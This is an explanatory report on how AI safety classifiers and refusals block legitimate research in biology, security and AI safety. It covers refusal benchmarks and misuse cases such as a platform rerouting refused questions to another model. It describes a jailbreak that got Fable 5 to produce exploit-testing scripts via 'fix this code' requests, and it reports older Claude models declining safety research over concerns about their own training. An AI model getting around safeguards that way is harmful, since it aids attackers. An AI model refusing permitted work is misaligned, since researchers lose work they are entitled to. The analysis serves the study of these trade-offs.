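The figure for cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a change in the rules, which now allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. That change helps people who look for flaws in source code, but it doesn't show that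 the classifier recognizes harmless requests better. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't say how often the old safeguards stopped harmless requests. If they stopped 10% of a researcher's harmless requests, a 60% reduction would leave 4% blocked, or 20% if they stopped half.

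### Why a model can rarely refuse and still be unavailable to a field

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes a test with prompts in seven languages, across 16 policy areas, on sensitive subjects that a model ought to answer. Through the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts, Mythos 5 refused 0.03%, and the older Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. At the same time, Fable 5 was passing most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

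These results are compatible because the test counts only prompts that the model declined to engage with. When a classifier sends a question to the weaker Opus 4.8, the user still gets an answer. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on, so these questions presumably counted as answered. A biologist could therefore have every question sent to Opus without raising the refusal rate.

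The choice of prompts probably matters too. If a third of the prompts had gone to Opus 4.8, and Opus had refused them at its usual rate, Fable's refusal rate would have been at least 0.1%, about ten times what Anthropic measured. So the test probably contained few questions like those a working virologist or penetration tester asks.

In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to every conversation, Fable 5's refusal rate was 0.49%. That is still low, but about 50 times the rate through the API, where researchers avoid those instructions.

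Other research also suggests that refusal rates depend on both the model and its safeguards. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defenses added to several models and measured how often each combination refused safe prompts, wholly or partly. Defenses based on fixed rules were the most likely to refuse harmless prompts that sounded ambiguous. A defense that first paraphrased the prompt caused the fewest refusals but gave weaker protection. Some defenses caused many refusals with one model but few with another. The prompts were general, so the results are weak evidence of how much research such defenses would stop.

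### Tests on AI safety research

Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse to help with AI safety research. The test in section 6.3.4 of the Fable 5 system card uses single requests for help with code that has a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model Anthropic had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but less often than all the older models. The card shows the rates in a chart but doesn't include the number of requests.

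The test uses single requests with an obvious purpose, so it leaves out much of what safety researchers do. An agent may work on an experiment for hours and become reluctant only at the step where it must train a model to lie. A researcher may also need jailbreak prompts or a story in which an AI sabotages its developer, and either request may look harmful out of context.

The test also measures only whether the model agrees to help. It wouldn't have detected the limit on frontier AI development that Fable 5 had at release, because the model still answered the affected requests, just less well. Anthropic later replaced that limit with a visible fallback, which it expected to flag more requests by mistake. It listed the sections of the card that it had revised for the change, and section 6.3.4 was not among them, so the published rates probably date from before the fallback.

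A 2026 case study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used longer tasks. The institute tested whether models acting as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently declined the work. Their stated reasons included concerns about the direction or scope of the research and about taking part in their own training.

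Both models are older than Mythos 5, so Anthropic may have fixed much of this since. But the institute's tasks were more like researchers' daily work than single coding requests are. Until someone repeats those tasks with a current model, Anthropic's low rates are good evidence about simple requests but weak evidence about long projects.

### Protein design

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent study of refusals in biology. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing or analyzing proteins. The requests in each set describe the same task but name different targets. For example, one set asks for a protein that binds tightly to the human receptor EGFR, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. In May 2026 the researchers sent each of the 141 requests five times to 19 models through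 their APIs.

They also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, because each asks for practical help making something more harmful and gives no defensive or medical purpose. The table shows how often seven of the models refused each kind of request.

| Model | Human proteins | Proteins from dangerous pathogens | Toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens | Requests a model should refuse |
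|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Refusals of requests about human proteins are the clearest evidence of lost research, since these proteins carry no biosecurity flag. Three models refused more than half of these requests. Two other Claude models refused at rates close to that of Opus 4.6, and the remaining 13 models on the panel refused 6% or less.

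Gemini and Grok answered nearly all the requests about human proteins and still refused nearly all the dangerous ones. DeepSeek V3.2 was just as useful to a researcher but refused only one of 75 attempts to get harmful help, so its low refusal rate doesn't mean it can distinguish legitimate requests from dangerous ones. A stricter model isn't necessarily better at this either. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins as Opus 4.6, which already refused every request in the most dangerous group.

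The study probably understates the loss in that group, because Weidener and colleagues count a refusal there as a success when they score how well a model separates safe requests from risky ones. These requests have a legitimate research context. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could become an antidote. Every Claude model in the study refused all of them. That may be the right policy for members of the public, but a toxicologist would count each refusal as lost work.

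Refusal rates varied widely by task. For human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. GPT-5.5, by contrast, refused 97% of the requests for analysis scripts, across all three kinds of target. Weidener and colleagues included those requests as a control because they expected a well-designed model to refuse almost none of them.

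Refusals do more damage when a project has many steps. If a project needs ten requests and a model has a one-in-three chance of refusing each, the chance of getting through all ten is about 2%. With a 4% chance of refusal, it is about 66%. This assumes that refusals are independent, which they aren't. A Claude user might get all the structure predictions and then be refused help with the enzyme design. In an earlier test that Weidener and colleagues describe, three of six leading models refused every task that required protein design software.

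There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to laboratories. The researchers generated the requests from templates, so nobody knows how closely the requests match what biologists ask. All the authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. They used other AI models to classify the responses, though those models mostly agreed with each other. The paper defines refusal differently in its methods and its results, but the difference affects only about 1% of responses, too few to explain the large gaps between models.

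A count of refusals also leaves out vague or incomplete answers. In about 16% of all responses, the model addressed the task but omitted something substantial. This group could include the deliberately general answers that OpenAI's models give to dual-use questions.

The results are better evidence about a company's whole service than about the model inside it. Nearly all the refusals from Claude models cited safety policy in a similar way, which suggests a filter rather than a separate judgment about each request. Weidener and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

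Anthropic called a fallback response from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That holds only if Opus answers, and the two newest Opus models in the study often didn't. The study did not test Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which have since taken over Fable's blocked biology requests. Sending those two models the same 141 requests could show how much the fallback helps a protein designer.

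### Defensive security

Campbell and colleagues collected requests that people wrote during a student cyber defense competition, while attackers were trying to get into their systems. This gives the requests an advantage over templates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system, 34.3% about malware and 22.7% to assess vulnerabilities, but none to analyze logs. A student who mostly analyzed logs would have thought the safeguards harmless even if a teammate working on malware had about a third of their requests refused.

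Wording mattered as well. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized to do the work and 11.6% of those in which students didn't. Students may have mentioned authorization mostly when the task sounded dangerous, which could explain the difference. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and repeated the same tasks, the rate dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused some of the refusals.

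These models date from 2024, and Anthropic has since moved much of the blocking into separate classifiers. The newer models may also treat claims of authorization differently. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The differences between tasks are therefore more useful today than the rates.

### Suicide, child protection and politics

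Anthropic's tests on other harmful subjects mainly measure how well the model responds to members of the public. Fable 5 refused none of the benign requests about suicide and self-harm through the API and 0.45% in the app. For child safety, the rates were zero and 0.12%. These rates are reassuring for a teacher or a worried parent, but they don't show whether the model will write 500 artificial posts by suicidal people for a psychologist who needs them to train a detector.

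The company also decides which refusals count as mistakes. In its child safety review, Anthropic lists as a strength that Mythos 5 refused to supply terms connected with child sexual abuse, even when the user gave a plausible reason. Someone who builds software to detect grooming may need those terms. Anthropic may be right to withhold them, but when it scores such refusals as correct, its results don't count any legitimate research they prevent.

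Social scientists who study persuasion may also have trouble getting the texts they need. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposing political views, the model refused more often than other recent Claude models. It mostly refused to write one-sided persuasive essays or to endorse a position. Often it wrote a short outline followed by counterarguments. That is reasonable for a voter who wants advice, but it wouldn't work in an experiment where participants have to read a one-sided text.

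The overall refusal rate combines 16 policy areas, so it doesn't show how the model handles hate speech or extremism. A useful test for those fields would measure labeling and writing separately.

### How a small share of traffic can be a large share of someone's work

Anthropic's estimate for its original limit on frontier AI development was about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This figure is unrelated to Mythos 5's 0.03% refusal rate. A small share of total traffic can still be a large share of the affected organizations' requests. Suppose 10,000 organizations send 100 requests each, for a total of one million. The limit then affects 300 requests. If all 300 come from 10 organizations, or 0.1% of the total, those organizations lose an average of 30 of their 100 requests each.

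The general rule is

**share of a group's work affected = affected share of all traffic ÷ the group's share of all traffic**

In the example, this is 0.03% divided by 0.1%, or 30%. This share depends heavily on how much the affected organizations use the model. If those 10 send 1% of all requests, they lose 3% of their work, but if they send only 0.03%, they lose all of it. Large AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, so 30% may be too high for them. For a small university group, the share could be closer to 100%.

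Even within the group, the average may not describe each organization. One of the 10 could lose all 100 of its requests while the other nine lose about 22 each.

The same reasoning applies to the figure of 5% of sessions. If biologists accounted for one session in 50 and the safeguards interrupted all of those sessions, that would add only two percentage points to the total. Anthropic could truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback even if every biologist's session had one.

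### What the companies don't publish

Researchers would learn more from separate rates for each field, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published what share of requests in virology, toxicology or malware analysis their safeguards stop, or how many of those blocks are mistakes. They also haven't said how many people appeal a block or restriction, how many succeed, or how long a decision takes. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether appeals are a practical remedy.

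Anthropic has much of the data it would need to estimate how much legitimate research its safeguards stop. When it released Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly, it said, to find and reduce false positives. Some customers have since received exemptions. The company could still take a random sample of blocked requests, remove names and confidential details, have outside biologists judge the requests, and publish how many they consider legitimate.

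The trusted access programs allow a better measurement. Anthropic could run Fable's ordinary biology classifier on requests that vetted scientists send to Mythos 5.1, without blocking any, and report how many it would have stopped. Nearly all of those would be legitimate research, because the company has already checked the scientists.

The result would apply only to the kinds of scientists who get into the program. It would also miss researchers who no longer ask.

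## Can a provider tell a researcher from an attacker, and does a block prevent harm?

Very few people who ask a commercial model about biology want to hurt anyone, so even with an accurate filter, most of the users blocked are honest. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm the blocks prevent, and the evidence on that is incomplete and partly out of date.

### Twenty thousand honest requests

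Suppose a provider receives a million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented because no provider has published the real ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 or 10 | About 20,000 |
| Answered | 0 or 1 | About 980,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 2,100 is malicious. A blocked request is almost 50 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, but the chance for a random request is only 1 in 100,000.

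Catching more of the malicious requests would barely change the share of blocked requests that are malicious, because there are only 10 to catch. Reducing false flags would help much more. Cutting the rate of false flags from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the number of honest requests blocked from 20,000 to 2,000. Honest and malicious requests would be equally common among those blocked only if the classifier flagged about one honest request in 100,000.

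According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the whole reduction came from honest requests, the 20,000 in the example would fall to 12,000.

At these odds, a single block is almost no evidence that the person who triggered it is an attacker, so a provider that closed accounts after one flag would nearly always be punishing an honest user. Blocking the request may still be right, because under the blocking rule a rare but terrible harm can outweigh thousands of small losses.

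### What else a company can look at

Besides the request itself, a provider can read the surrounding conversation, check who the user is, and watch for patterns over time.

**Context** helps because a question about how a virus evades immunity is less suspicious alongside a vaccine plan than alongside a plan to get around export controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the warning signs of a disguised request may appear only in the whole interaction. But an attacker can write a convincing vaccine plan, and an honest scientist may give no background. Reading more context also means examining unpublished papers and grant applications that users uploaded for other reasons.

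**Identity checks** make malicious requests rarer among the people who pass. But the company then holds scientists' identity documents alongside records of what they asked, and anyone who stole both would learn who studies which pathogen. A genuine university post also doesn't show what the research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the program's real goal. Such a scientist could pass an identity check and truthfully answer every question about their intentions.

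**Patterns over many requests** can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single message. In one of the company's other cases, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and divided the work among many sessions, so that only someone who could connect the sessions would have seen its full purpose.

Suppose three people each send 100 requests to the classifier in the example. An ordinary user would have about two flagged, and an attacker who asked only malicious questions would have about 95, so the company could easily tell them apart. But a virologist who studies bird flu all day might have 90 flagged, and the company couldn't tell from the number of flags alone that she wasn't an attacker.

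Someone would then have to read her conversations. Suppose the 20,000 blocked requests came from 2,000 accounts and a reviewer spent half an hour on each account. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person. They might uncover one or two attackers, and the reviewer would have read the private work of nearly 2,000 honest people.

The company also has to store the requests to find patterns in them, as Anthropic already does for its most capable models.

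### The chikungunya grant

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The applicant wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade immunity, and to select more harmful versions in live animals. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help biologists prepare vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

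The grant application suggested that civilians would do the work, but at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though its classifier appeared to have blocked every exchange about the grant.

The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform hid its users' location and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content of requests. Its developers treated the scientists as customers annoyed by Anthropic's filters, and built a system to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

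Anthropic closed the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator was back within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude edited some of the written results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

"What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article. Anthropic wrote that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

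The September report describes four more cases in biology:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in roughly an hour. The classifier let this through because the proposal was about weakening a virus.
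- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, in projects that they described as largely medical. The classifier let most of this through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

### What the closures are evidence of

Supporters of blocking can point out that the classifier stopped the chikungunya request and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. The block also led Anthropic to the platform. If a company answered a request and only flagged it for investigation, the user would have the answer before staff finished investigating.

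The cases are also good evidence that classifiers are not enough, since the orthopoxvirus and toxin work got past them. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use research, and it now considers trusted access the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers.

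Weber went further than Anthropic's evidence. He told Volz that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, whereas Anthropic had described working scientists whose purpose it couldn't determine. Weber may be right, but the published facts don't establish it.

People who want wider access can cite the same facts. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company closed both toxin accounts for breaking its rule on supported regions, which it can enforce without proof of dangerous research. Scientists in excluded countries have to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are making a weapon or a vaccine, so hiding it is weak evidence of a harmful purpose.

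Concealing the subject of the research is stronger evidence that a user is an attacker. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins. But researchers sometimes have to keep unpublished work confidential.

Outsiders can't check any of these judgments while the names and conversations remain secret. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". WDBO reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and that a researcher had announced his resignation two days before the report appeared, saying that AI companies were not acting responsibly. Anthropic might have wanted to look vigilant, but it probably wasn't concerned only with its image, because it also disclosed that the banned operator returned within days and that Claude had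 written much of the code for sending refused questions elsewhere.

None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, the models Anthropic restricts most, so they don't show what someone would have done with either model.

### Novices in a laboratory

A block can prevent harm only if the model would have helped the attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce doesn't cause disease.

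The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The trial's three core tasks were, in order, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

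The models seemed to help with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. People with the models also got further through the procedures, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

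The safety classifiers were off during the trial, so its result is an estimate of the most that a perfect filter could have prevented. If unrestricted models don't help novices make a virus, blocking the models can't stop many novices. This result is the best experimental evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns an untrained person into a weapon maker.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the sequence. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

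The models in the trial are also old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Anthropic now says that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so the company and its critics can both accept the result. They disagree about models released a year later. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

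Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect on computer-based work. Novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, but the effect was large enough to be clear.

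The two results are consistent if a model is better at explaining a procedure than at helping someone carry it out. Novices may be able to answer hard questions about viruses long before they can make one. If so, filters that stop explanations prevent less harm than scores on written tests suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Those safeguards were much narrower than Fable's, so the figure is better evidence about safeguards in 2025 than about the current filters.

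### Experts with newer models

The people in Anthropic's September cases were trained scientists, and the company's 2026 trials suggest that newer models can help such people considerably. Besides the crop fungus exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic had chemists with doctorates plan attacks with new chemical agents, seven using the model and three using only the internet. It reports that those with the model did significantly better. However, the comparison group was very small, and the plans still depended on steps in physics and large-scale production that the model couldn't solve.

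Anthropic found that the model was more helpful to people who knew more. They could spot its mistakes, including arithmetic errors and confident estimates it had made up. The filters may therefore prevent the most harm among professionals, whose legitimate work they also interrupt most.

A later exercise gives some idea of what attackers would lose if a block moved them to a weaker model. The newsletter thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that reports by teams using the model would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If the two figures are comparable, an attacker moved to Opus 5.5 would lose almost half of the time saved.

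None of the reports in these exercises has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Saving time may not matter much to a state that can spend years on a weapon. But a weapons program needs many such pieces of work, and a small team without a state's resources might give up if each took weeks. The trials can't show how often that would happen.

### Where blocked users go

Blocking a model from helping an attacker prevents little harm when another model gives the same help. The chikungunya platform shows that some users will go elsewhere. Anthropic says something similar happened when the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by collecting its answers. Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

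The bird flu researcher also switched to other models, but these could do little more than clerical work, so the block probably reduced the help the researcher got. A block's effect therefore depends on the best model the attacker can still use, and a commercial provider controls only its own models.

Open-weight models limit what blocks can achieve, because people can run them without the developer's filters. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to biology, an open-weight model would match the June version of Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027, and a block would have delayed a determined attacker by several months.

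The gap in biology may be longer, since some developers leave virology data out of training. But it may be shorter in practice if an attacker doesn't need the best model. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost no harmful requests in the protein design study, though that doesn't show that its answers would work.

Distillation could also narrow the gap. Anthropic says its research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The safeguards don't carry over to the copy. The company says it observed more than 151 million exchanges in a distillation campaign by Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, but if its finding is right, blocking biology questions won't be enough to keep biological abilities out of rival models.

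A delay is most useful when defenders can use the time to prepare. Four months is long enough to fix many software flaws but usually too short to develop a vaccine. In biology, defenders would have to use the delay for measures that work against many threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or detecting outbreaks sooner, and the filters don't provide those measures.

Blocks can still prevent some harm when open-weight models are available. The largest of these models need expensive hardware or a hosting company, and some attackers will lack the skill or patience to switch. But people have sometimes bypassed commercial safeguards, so a block doesn't always stop attackers who stay with a provider. Nobody has measured how many attackers give up after a block, how many get around it, and how many switch to another model. In the invented example for the blocking rule, the decision changed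 when a block prevented about 6% of the harm, and we don't know from current evidence whether the real share is above or below that.

### Findings that would change the value of a block

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more people would produce the most useful finding. If novices with an unrestricted Mythos model completed the sequence several times as often as those without it, the case for broad filters would be much stronger. If a trial large enough to detect a doubling found no difference, providers would have less reason to block basic and intermediate questions. That result would be weak evidence about trained scientists, who need to be tested separately.

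The comparison group matters as much as the size. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet, which was the right way to test whether AI helps. To test whether a block helps, researchers would have to compare an unrestricted Mythos model with what an attacker could use after being blocked, either Fable with its fallback to Opus or the best open-weight model. The value of blocking would depend on how much worse people did with those alternatives, and would be very small if they did about as well.

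Providers could learn more by sharing records of blocked accounts that they had good reason to think malicious. They could then see how many of these users reappeared at another company and whether they got an answer there. If they often got one, one company's filter would be less valuable and the case for common standards would be stronger. These records wouldn't cover models that people download and run privately, so researchers would also have to keep testing open-weight models on virology and toxicology. Blocking would be much less valuable once an open-weight model gave trained biologists as much practical help as Mythos does.

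## Who should decide what may be researched?

Until someone runs those trials, whoever limits research has to guess about harm. AI companies make most of these decisions now. Universities, an independent body or the state could make some of them instead. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two strongest models.

### Four candidates

A provider can see misuse that others can't. Anthropic discovered the platform behind the chikungunya grant by following up a blocked request, and no university had the records to do that. A provider can also change a filter within days, and it is accountable for an attack that its model makes possible. But it may compete with the researchers it blocks, and it bears little of the harm when it blocks too much. It is also poorly placed to judge whether a study is worth doing. Its staff can recognize a question about snake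 venom, but they may need a toxicologist to tell them whether the experiment could lead to a drug.

Universities have judged risky studies for decades. In the United States, institutional review boards protect people who take part in research, and biosafety committees check work with pathogens and modified genes. These reviewers can look at a whole project, talk to the scientist and ask for changes instead of refusing. A board could let the graduate student who studies extremist recruitment generate artificial posts as long as she stored them securely. However, federal rules tell institutional review boards not to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so the boards are not responsible for weighing misuse by strangers. Few members could say how much a particular model adds to the information already in libraries. Universities also have an interest in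 approving studies, because they gain grants and prestige from them.

An independent body could check researchers once and vouch for them to every provider. The Nigerian laboratory working on Lassa fever could then apply in one place, to people who have no model to sell and no stake in the study. If the providers paid for the body, it would have a reason to please them, and if the applicants paid, it would have a reason to admit them. It would also know little about what researchers did after admission unless the providers shared their records. And it could become as cautious as the companies, because the public would blame it for one bad admission but would rarely hear about a good scientist it turned away.

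Only the state can bind every provider at once. It has intelligence about weapons programs, and voters and courts can correct it, at least in principle. It also has some technical staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 assessments of models by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the center had no permanent legal standing, and the administration had pushed out a new director after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. The state also has its own interests, and an agency that exploits software flaws may not want every defender to find them. The Center for AI Safety relayed a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

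### The order of June 12

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

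The US government cited national security when it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials had reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too.

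Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly, so the possibility that users could easily get past Fable's safeguards was a serious worry. If they could, the Center for AI Safety argued, the risk might be large enough to justify government action had it come from any other technology. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." David Sacks, a Trump adviser, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

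The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read their report, described their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

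Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. A script that shows a patch works may also show how to attack an unpatched system. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating an exploit, but later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the order withheld very little from attackers.

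Alex Stamos organized the security specialists' open letter, whose signatories came from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Johns Hopkins University. They accepted that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that the models "are not uniquely good", and they listed others that could reproduce the findings. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) summarized their four requests for future policy, which were that regulators consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly with time to fix problems, and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

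The order met none of these requests. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other departments had formally reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He didn't describe the evaluation's findings. In a letter of June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already asked the department what principled distinctions it drew between advanced models. OpenAI offered similar abilities through its Daybreak program, which the order didn't cover.

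The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, though the order covered nearly every foreigner. A user who sends a prompt never receives the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of its technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, which the government lifted a week later.

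### The terms of the restoration

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a set of trusted US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

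Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It opened a program through HackerOne for reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The jailbreak that took Fable offline would have scored low on the first criterion.

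None of the published conditions compensated researchers for the extra false positives from the classifier that Anthropic trained to stop Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. But Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the stricter filter had done what she had predicted, that every American company was now under pressure to block too much, and that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. She runs a company that sells security services to such defenders, but her complaint matches Anthropic's own account of the classifier's drawbacks.

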